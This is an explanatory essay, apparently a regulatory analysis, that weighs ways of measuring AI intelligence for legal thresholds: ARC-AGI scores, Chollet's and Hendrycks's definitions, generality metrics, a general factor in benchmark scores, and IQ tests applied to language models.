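The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software around the model. Under the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 38.6% at medium effort on the standard set-up and 99.9% at high effort with the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6. Fable leads on the standard set-up, but Astra leads with the adapter. If a law set its threshold at 75%, the regulator's choice of set-up would determine whether Astra exceeded it.

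High scores also don't establish how efficient the models are in Chollet's sense. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, but that comparison counts only actions inside the game and leaves out what the model learned in training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. Faisal mentions a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. If it learned from little enough data, it could be more intelligent by Chollet's definition than a much larger model that scores 95%, yet few regulators would want to supervise the smaller model more closely.

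ARC scores may also be a poor guide to which developers have unusual resources. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on an open-source model. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics cards for twelve hours, and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using a single, larger card for nine hours. The winning score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, still described frontier reasoning at that time as limited by the knowledge models had covered. The foundation now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It builds each new test to expose what current models still can't do, so 80% on one version means something different from 80% on the next.

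### Intelligence and achievement

Psychologists make a related distinction between intelligence and achievement. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, in *Defining intelligence* (2024), describe intelligence as the capacity to reach novel goals. Achievement is what someone has learned to do through teaching and practice. A student who has worked through twenty years of past papers may do very well in an exam without being quick to learn anything else. Gignac and Szodorai think much of what AI systems show on tests is better described as achievement, because training has prepared the systems for the kinds of task they meet. In 2007, Legg and Hutter similarly argued that the ability to solve a hard problem immediately comes from experience rather than intelligence.

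Either property could matter to a regulator. If a model can give someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, it makes no difference whether the model reasoned its way there or memorised the steps, so the right evidence is an achievement test on the dangerous task. Intelligence matters for tasks nobody has tested, including those a model might learn after release, when users give it new documents and tools. To measure it, the regulator would need problems unlike anything in the training data and would have to keep them secret. A general exam of familiar questions measures neither property well, since it doesn't test the dangerous task or the ability to learn a new one.

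### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as visual processing below it and narrow ones such as mental rotation below those. Psychologists arrived at the hierarchy through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. Most major one-on-one intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly.

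The definition gives ten broad abilities ten points each, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
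| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage reflect failures at simple tasks. The system must recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day in one sample task, and the ending of a novel draft it read the day before in another. Both models also earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

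The score has a ceiling in every ability because it uses an educated adult as the standard. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Claude, which worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, couldn't score any higher. Puzzles like ARC fall under on-the-spot reasoning, so progress on them would also move the total very little. A model with full marks in that ability and GPT-5's scores elsewhere would total 60.

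The definition deliberately has a ceiling because it is meant to describe human-level breadth rather than danger or economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues put AI that can engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure in separate categories, and say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A regulator who waited for a score of 100 could therefore act years too late on the risks that most safety laws address.

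The tests also leave some choices open. Hendrycks and colleagues describe workarounds, such as using a very long prompt in place of long-term memory or a search engine in place of accurate recall, and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. But companies sell models with these workarounds included, so regulators would have to decide whether a legal test of the product allows them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. The paper also credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results.

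Equal weighting is the most disputed choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed score adds nine points to the total, though it's doubtful that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise much the same concern about their own total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the sum.

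### Capability and generality as separate quantities

A total of 57 could come from a system that handles every easy task and no hard ones, or from one with brilliant and hopeless patches. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate the two with a curve. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty which the agent solves. Then:

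capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality Γ = 1 ÷ S

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and no task beyond it, and it grows as the agent solves harder tasks while failing easier ones.

Suppose a steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5, and its spread is √(25 − 25), or 0, so its generality is infinite. A patchy agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25), or 5, and its generality is 0.2. The steady agent is much easier to regulate, because anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict whether the agent will solve it.

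Generality in this sense differs from even scores across subjects. In an example by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents each average 0.625 on six tasks. The agent with more even scores fails every question in one domain, whichever task the questions appear in, while the other reliably solves easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones. How even the scores are depends on how the examiner groups the questions into tasks.

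Capability and generality can also vary separately in real data. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between them was 0.03. On a test of letter sequences, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 human participants. The programs could continue some difficult sequences that followed such progressions, but failed on easy ones that didn't.

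Capability and generality describe one agent at a time, unlike the statistical general factor, which depends on who else took the tests. This would help a regulator, because a developer couldn't change a rival's score by releasing a hundred near-copies of its own model. But it holds only when a task's difficulty is based on the task itself, such as the number of items to remember, rather than on how other agents performed. The results also depend on which difficulty scale is used. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated 419 programs that classify iris flowers, more capable programs tended to be less general on one scale (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general on another (0.11). A law that used this method would need an agreed difficulty scale covering everything from contract drafting to virology.

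### The case for dropping "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. They say intelligence tests for language models rest on three assumptions, which they call generality, stability and realism. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks, stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism is the belief that a real inner property produces the performance.

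Dhar and colleagues then argue that an evaluator can accept generality without the other two. In their thought experiment, three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three games and succeeds. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that serves all the games. The example is weaker than it looks, because the successful engineer also worked from a list of tasks, just a longer one. Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, and someone has to choose that distribution. If a law used this definition, that choice would determine which models counted as general.

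The paper also claims that a sound evaluation must include generality, because two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks. That is a good reason to look at the whole difficulty curve, but it also counts against defining generality as an average. The paper credits its formula for spread to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but the formula measures how widely successes are scattered around their average difficulty, so it penalises a model for solving more tasks. It gives the patchy agent from the earlier example a generality of 0.15, and an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 10 only 0.11. The 2021 formula gives that second agent infinite generality.

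The remaining premise is that stability and realism add nothing useful. Dhar and colleagues report that ARC-AGI scores poorly predict rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. They also argue that tasks with overlapping demands would produce correlated scores even if no single capacity produced them. The LMArena comparison is weak evidence, since voters may reward a pleasant style as much as ability. The argument about overlap is stronger, and it means a regulator can use test scores without first deciding whether machine intelligence is real.

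The regulator still needs a reason to think that results on tested tasks predict results on untested ones. Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem that averaging over n tasks reduces the estimation error by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give roughly a tenth of the error of one. But the theorem assumes that evaluators draw the tasks independently from the same distribution as the tasks they want to predict. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to mark, and the uses that worry lawmakers are rare, so the assumption is least safe when predicting performance in those uses.

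Dhar and colleagues also answer three objections. To the objection that developers already train models on many tasks, they reply that evaluators still base claims about intelligence on single benchmarks. To the objection that intelligence is real, they reply that it may be, but that assuming so has no practical use. To the objection that a specialised system doesn't need generality if it does its job, they reply that narrow systems tend to break when the tasks change. That is a good reason for buyers to be wary, but it should not reassure regulators much, because a brittle system that designs viruses needs to work only once to do harm.

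### Three test cases

Suppose a specialist system solves every virology problem up to difficulty 20 and nothing else, and virology makes up a tenth of all tasks at each difficulty. Its universal intelligence would be low because it earns no reward in most environments. It would also score low on Chollet's measure unless it could learn other skills. On the Hendrycks scale it might earn a point or two for science. By the 2021 formulas, its capability over all tasks is 2 and its spread is 6, so the steady agent that never gets past difficulty 5 has both a higher capability and a lower spread. Yet the specialist would get full marks on a virology achievement test, and a biosecurity agency would want to see that result.

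A model that is middling at everything does better on most of these measures. It would score about 50 on the Hendrycks scale and collect some reward in many of Legg and Hutter's environments. Its score on Chollet's measure could be high or low, depending on how much training it needed. Its generality is also undetermined, because "middling" describes both the steady agent and the patchy one. A regulator might reasonably leave the steady agent alone, since its limits are known, and test the patchy one further to learn which hard tasks it can do.

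The third case is a pair of models with equal averages but opposite strengths. Model A scores 90 in biology and 10 in law, and Model B scores the reverse. For comparison, Model C scores 50 in each. The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, so a low score in one field pulls the result down much further.

| Model | Biology | Law | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
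|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The three models have the same arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is higher when the same total is spread more evenly, which suits the engine analogy, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If we convert GPT-5's ten scores to percentages, their geometric mean is 0, because memory storage is 0. Scoring one point out of ten for memory storage would raise the geometric mean to about 49, while the arithmetic mean would go from 57 to 58. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold based on the geometric mean, or stay below it, by changing one weak ability.

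Neither mean separates A from B, and no formula that treats the two fields alike could. Most of the other definitions don't settle the matter either. Legg and Hutter's would favour whichever field had the simpler environments, and Chollet's would favour whichever model had learned from less. If A and B have mirror-image difficulty curves in the two fields, their capability and generality are identical. A law that applied to models with a geometric mean of 45 or more would cover C and exempt A, the model with the most knowledge of biology. To treat A differently from B, the regulator has to consider the biology score separately or give it more weight, which requires judging which abilities are dangerous.

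## The general factor in benchmark scores

Models with exactly opposite strengths, like A and B, are rare in practice. A language model that beats another on science questions usually beats it at coding and mathematics too. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a set is positively correlated, a positive manifold. A correlation (r) is 1 when scores on two tests rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If the correlations are high enough, one number can summarise results on many tests, though it may not measure a single general ability.

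### Spearman's inference

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single hidden quantity, g, to explain this pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between ability tests in humans is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that researchers have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

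In modern notation, Spearman's theory splits each test score into two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here g is the test-taker's general ability, λᵢ (the test's loading) is how strongly the score on test i depends on g, and sᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If all scores are on a common scale and the sᵢ are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

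Spearman inferred from the observed correlations that g caused them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of correlated scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces them. Anyone can compute psychometric g from a table of positive correlations, but several theories explain those correlations without psychological g.

### Three tests, worked through

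Ilić and Gignac's data provide a small example. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. GSM8K consists of school word problems in arithmetic, and the third test covers statistics, algebra and econometrics. Across 591 models, the correlations were:

| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Maths knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 |
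| Maths knowledge | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. We first rescale each test so that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. If we simply add the three scores, the variance of the sum equals the sum of all nine numbers in the table:

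3 + 2 × (0.58 + 0.61 + 0.80) = 6.98

PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1. With three equal weights, this means dividing this figure by 3, which gives 2.33, or 77.6% of the total variance. The weights that maximize this share (0.53, 0.59 and 0.60) raise it only to 77.7%, and the sum weighted this way is the first principal component. The other two components account for about 16% and 7%.

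With uncorrelated tests the first component would take a third of the variance, and with perfectly correlated tests all of it. For k tests with an average correlation of r̄, equal weights give a minimum:

share of first component ≥ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄) ÷ k

In factor analysis, the common factor is meant to explain only what the tests share. Applied to the same table, Spearman's equations give HellaSwag a loading of √(0.58 × 0.61 ÷ 0.80), or 0.67, and the other two tests loadings of 0.87 and 0.92. A squared loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, and the three squares average 68%. PCA gives 78% because its component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

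Checking Spearman's theory takes at least four tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test is Winogrande, in which a model picks the word that fits a gap in a sentence. Its correlations with GSM8K (0.69) and maths knowledge (0.73) both imply a loading of about 0.79. Its correlation with HellaSwag should then be the product of the two tests' loadings, 0.67 × 0.79, or 0.53, but it is actually 0.95. The two language tests evidently share something besides g that the arithmetic tests don't.

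### Studies of language models

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed GPT-3 and its contemporaries on tasks from a collection called HELM. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few language models, but a second statistical method produced much the same groups of tasks.

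Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities beneath g, based on human intelligence research, but that model did not produce a usable solution. Models with one or two factors fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test depends on g and some also depend on a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They also had to allow three pairs of tests, including HellaSwag and Winogrande, to correlate beyond what these factors explained.

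Later studies used harder benchmarks and newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard that includes four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work, and found that these four did not form a separate factor.

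Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the organisation's capability index. All the large weights in the first component are positive. The second component, which is only borderline distinguishable from noise, gives positive weights to benchmarks on which a model operates software as an agent, and negative weights to benchmarks of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models.

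| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | factor analysis, three rotated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | bifactor model | 66% for g |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onward | PCA, with missing scores estimated | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
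| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their three factors, turning the axes so that each lined up with a cluster of tests. Rotation divides the shared variance among the factors, so their 33% is not the size of a general factor. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the minimum formula an unrotated first component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests implies at least 75% by PCA, close to the figures from 2026. Their reported 66% is lower because the bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to knowledge and reading.

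The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% with five tests but 51% with 39. The five-benchmark study would therefore show a higher share than Epoch AI's much larger set even if the tests in both were equally correlated. Epoch AI's set includes video, spatial puzzles and computer use as well as written questions. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, and errors in those estimates could lower or raise the share.

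More precise tests correlate more strongly with each other because less of each score is luck. Ilić and Gignac's tests contained a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests, compared with 0.73 across all 12. That is still higher than in humans, but the 12 tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human battery, and none measured spatial reasoning, short-term memory or speed.

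Finally, testing a wide range of models inflates the share of variance that the first component explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 19 models, from Llama 2, which was weak on every benchmark, to the consistently strong o1-preview. Removing each benchmark's linear trend over time reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, so general improvement over the years explains only part of the factor.

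### The factor over time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also groups models by release period. On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. The paper attributes the fall to developers moving from a shared approach of building ever larger models to more specialised designs. On four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, after reasoning models arrived.

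These comparisons rest on very few models, with seven in each of the two main periods and four in the last. The paper tested its factors by shuffling the scores 10,000 times to see how large a component could arise by chance. In each of the two main periods, one factor passed this test and a second did not. The last period had too few models to test. Noise could also explain the fall, even if models have not become more specialised. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two main periods, and when scores bunch near a benchmark's ceiling, noise makes up more of the remaining differences between models, which lowers correlations.

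The paper's evidence for hidden trade-offs between abilities is weaker still. After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, which the paper interprets as gains in one ability at the expense of another. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Subtracting the average makes the five remainders add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

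### From one factor to one ability

The case for a single underlying ability starts from the positive correlations between benchmark scores and the large share of variation explained by the first dimension. If that dimension does not result only from the researchers' choice of models and tests, the simplest explanation seems to be that one ability helps models on every test. A model with more of this ability should then do better on tasks nobody has tested.

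The positive correlations are well established, and other collections of benchmarks show results similar to those in the table. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%.

It is less clear whether one dimension is enough, partly because the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu reports that another 2026 study, using a more permissive rule, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues could label their second and third components reasoning and programming, but when *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis on 32 benchmarks, most components had no clear topic.

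Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first using one general factor and then using three. Three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the benchmark's total variance is 1. The gain appeared with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but with methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted worse than one. The extra factors therefore seem to carry only a little real information.

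### Ancestry, size and date

Standard factor analysis treats each test-taker as a separate case, but language models often aren't separate. If a leaderboard contains fifty near-copies of one model and fifty of a better one, any two tests will correlate almost perfectly across the hundred entries, because there are effectively only two cases and a straight line passes through any two points.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face. To reduce duplication, they removed groups with nearly identical scores, then models with similar names and the same number of parameters. The results hardly changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. This rules out obvious duplicates as the main cause of the general factor, but models with different names can still be derived from the same parent model, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet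 text. Zhu's 96 entries also include the same model at several effort settings.

The general factor may also reflect model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor mostly reflects parameter count, because bigger models do better on nearly everything. According to Zhu, Kearns found that removing the expected effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. If the general factor were only size, a regulator would gain little by switching from compute to benchmark scores. But among Ilić and Gignac's models, parameter count correlated with g at only 0.54, so size accounted for less than a third of the variance in general scores.

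Developers of the newest models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 15 percentage points, from 74.5%.

If larger and later models have more general ability, these adjustments for size or date remove some of the real differences in that ability along with the coincidences, so what they remove is not just an illusion. Models of similar size or age still differ in a common direction, and the adjusted figures show by how much.

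### The choice of benchmarks

A first component can only summarise the tests researchers include. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tasks in Danish. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5%. That share is larger than in most studies of supposedly general ability, so a high percentage doesn't show that a factor is broad. The creativity factor also remained after the study controlled for reasoning ability, which suggests that two sets of tests can each have a strong common factor without it being the same factor.

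Selecting questions can also produce positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is normal practice for making a test reliable, but it removes the questions on which otherwise strong models do worse. Epoch AI suspects a different bias, that benchmarks attract attention when the top models score poorly on them. A set of well-known benchmarks may therefore be a poor sample of everything models could do.

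### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once.

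If a company doubles its spending on both coding data and biology data for each new model, its coding and biology scores will correlate almost perfectly across releases, even if training on one subject does nothing for the other. No analysis of those scores alone could show whether it does. To find out, someone would have to train a model further on coding only and check whether its biology scores improved.

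Dhar and colleagues' point about overlapping demands dates back to 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that people's test scores might correlate because the tests sample overlapping sets of small, independent skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills and each test needs 80 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 64, which gives a correlation of 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. With 12 tests, the first component would account for about 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found, even though the example includes no general ability. In another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow.

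AI's history has examples of both of Epoch AI's worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as mild evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

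Newer evidence supports the other side. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers probably never trained them. On a large programming benchmark, models also do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. The article still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. It mentions one possibility close to the deep view, that gains come largely from models reasoning coherently over longer stretches of text.

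Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark, free of contamination, and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. In a similar test, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models image versions of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, solved 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 only 28%, compared with about 81% for people. This is the clearest failure of the general factor to carry over to a new task, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models may also have had trouble reading the images rather than reasoning about them, because they did much better on a text version.

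The evidence fits a mixture of the two worlds better than either one alone. The more separate the abilities are, the less a regulator can learn from a general score about a specialist such as the virology system.

### Differences between models and mechanisms inside them

A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It would not identify anything inside a particular model, even if scores correlated entirely because the tests drew on a shared underlying ability. Suppose all models had an identical mechanism for understanding English. Every written test would depend on it, but it would contribute nothing to the factor, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models' scores. The factor might also reflect something outside the models, such as how much money each developer had.

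Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This suggests that the two abilities can vary separately, since training that improved one should not have worsened the other if a single ability governed both. But the study compared different models, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

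The same limit applies when people and models take the same tests, because the factor that explains differences among people may not explain differences among models.

### Ranking models without explaining them

A regulator can reply that a general score could still rank models, whatever produces the correlations, just as a cost-of-living index is useful although no single force sets all prices. Good evidence supports a limited version of this claim. In Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model, g accounted for only 66% of the variance in the average test but 94% of the variance in the total score on all 12 tests, because the parts specific to each test largely cancel when the scores are added.

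The exact weights hardly matter either. In the three-test example, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* emphasizes a 6.4-degree "rotation" in the weights when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was added to its five-benchmark data, but weights that far apart still have a cosine similarity above 0.99 and would put most models in nearly the same order.

The first component ranks models most reliably when they are far apart in ability. Heavy legal duties usually fall on the few best models, which are close together in both release date and ability, and the general factor is weaker within such a group. This is a problem for using the first component as a legal score, wherever the threshold is set.

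A good ranking also gives little information about any particular skill. If we use a model's position on the first component of the three-test example to guess its HellaSwag score, the typical error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 21 if we knew nothing about the model. HellaSwag is one of the tests used to compute the component, so the error would probably be larger for a dangerous skill that no benchmark in the set covers.

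## IQ tests given to language models

The general factor ranks models only against one another. An IQ score seems more informative because it places a model on a scale that people already use for themselves. A lawmaker who reads that a model has an IQ of 151 may conclude that it is cleverer than almost everyone alive, and could easily write that number into a statute. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on how testers obtain it.

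### How a human IQ is made

The first intelligence test had a narrow purpose. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon devised it in 1905 to help officials in Paris identify children who needed special classes. Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* explains that they built tests for each age group, with the average score as the norm, and wanted the results to agree with an outside criterion such as teachers' assessments.

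Modern publishers also start from a population, such as the adults of one country. They write more questions than they need, try them on people from that population, and keep the ones that separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. They drop a question that everyone gets right. Then they give the finished test to a norm sample, a group that resembles the population in age, education and other respects. The sample's results turn a raw score (the number of correct answers) into an IQ:

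IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) ÷ sample standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the sample's scores spread around their mean. The 100 and the 15 are conventions.

If the norm sample for a 35-puzzle test averages 18 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5, someone who solves 25 is 7 answers, or 1.4 standard deviations, above the mean. Their IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.4, or 121, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of people score lower. When raw scores don't follow a bell curve, publishers usually rank them and give each score the IQ that would have the same share of people below it on a bell curve. They also publish separate norms for different ages, so the same raw score on timed puzzles gives a 75-year-old a higher IQ than a 25-year-old.

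An IQ score is useful mainly because it predicts things outside the test, such as performance at school or work. Even Akbay, who is critical of the tests, treats these predictions as their main outside support. Akbay thinks the rest of the justification is circular, because researchers defined intelligence through tests and then judged those tests largely by their correlations with other tests, without an independent benchmark.

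### What changes when the test-taker is a model

The conversion formula works on any raw score, whoever or whatever produced it. If each of the 35 puzzles has six possible answers, choosing answers by rolling a die will get about six right, which the formula converts to an IQ of 64. A die has no intelligence, so being able to calculate an IQ doesn't show that the result means anything.

Several of the earlier steps also have no clear counterpart for a model. Publishers choose questions that some people get right and others get wrong, which excludes abilities that nearly all adults share. Models can lack some of these abilities. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that checks whether models answer simple questions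 consistently across retries and slight rewordings. IQ tests leave out most questions of this kind because they would reveal little about people.

The norm sample is a bigger obstacle, because an IQ gives a person's position in a population they belong to, and a model belongs to no human population. A model also has no age, so testers have to pick an age group for it when they use the norms of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, as *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) did. Time limits are a similar problem, because a 25-minute limit constrains a person, while a model's speed depends on the hardware and on how much reasoning the tester allows.

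Decades of research connect people's IQ scores with their later performance. No comparable body of evidence exists for language models, and the human results can't substitute for it unless the test works the same way for both.

### A short program with a nearly average IQ

Computer programs took IQ tests long before language models did. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (2003), by Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, describes a program of about 960 lines. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, letter codes and finding the odd one out, and applied a fixed routine to each. Its IQ averaged about 96 across twelve tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and about 60 on two others.

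People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other things, so a short test can indicate a wide range of abilities that it doesn't examine. Sanghi and Dowe built a program that had the tested skills but could do almost nothing else.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests. IBM's Watson had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman wanted a better measure than a game. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They agreed that IQ tests were a better goal than chess or quizzes, but noted that the 2003 program had already passed some. If examiners kept only the types of question that current machines failed, the test would work like a sophisticated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from software. They also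 argued that IQ tests rest on assumptions about test-takers and the distribution of their abilities that no longer hold for machines. They proposed deriving questions from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind Legg and Hutter's definition, so that a question's difficulty would come from its formal complexity rather than from how many people fail it.

The 2003 program is only partly comparable to today's language models, which have no hand-written routine for each type of puzzle and can also write software and summarise contracts. It shows that a program can get a respectable IQ score without having general ability, so a particular model's general ability should be checked on other tasks.

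### Maxim Lott's running scores

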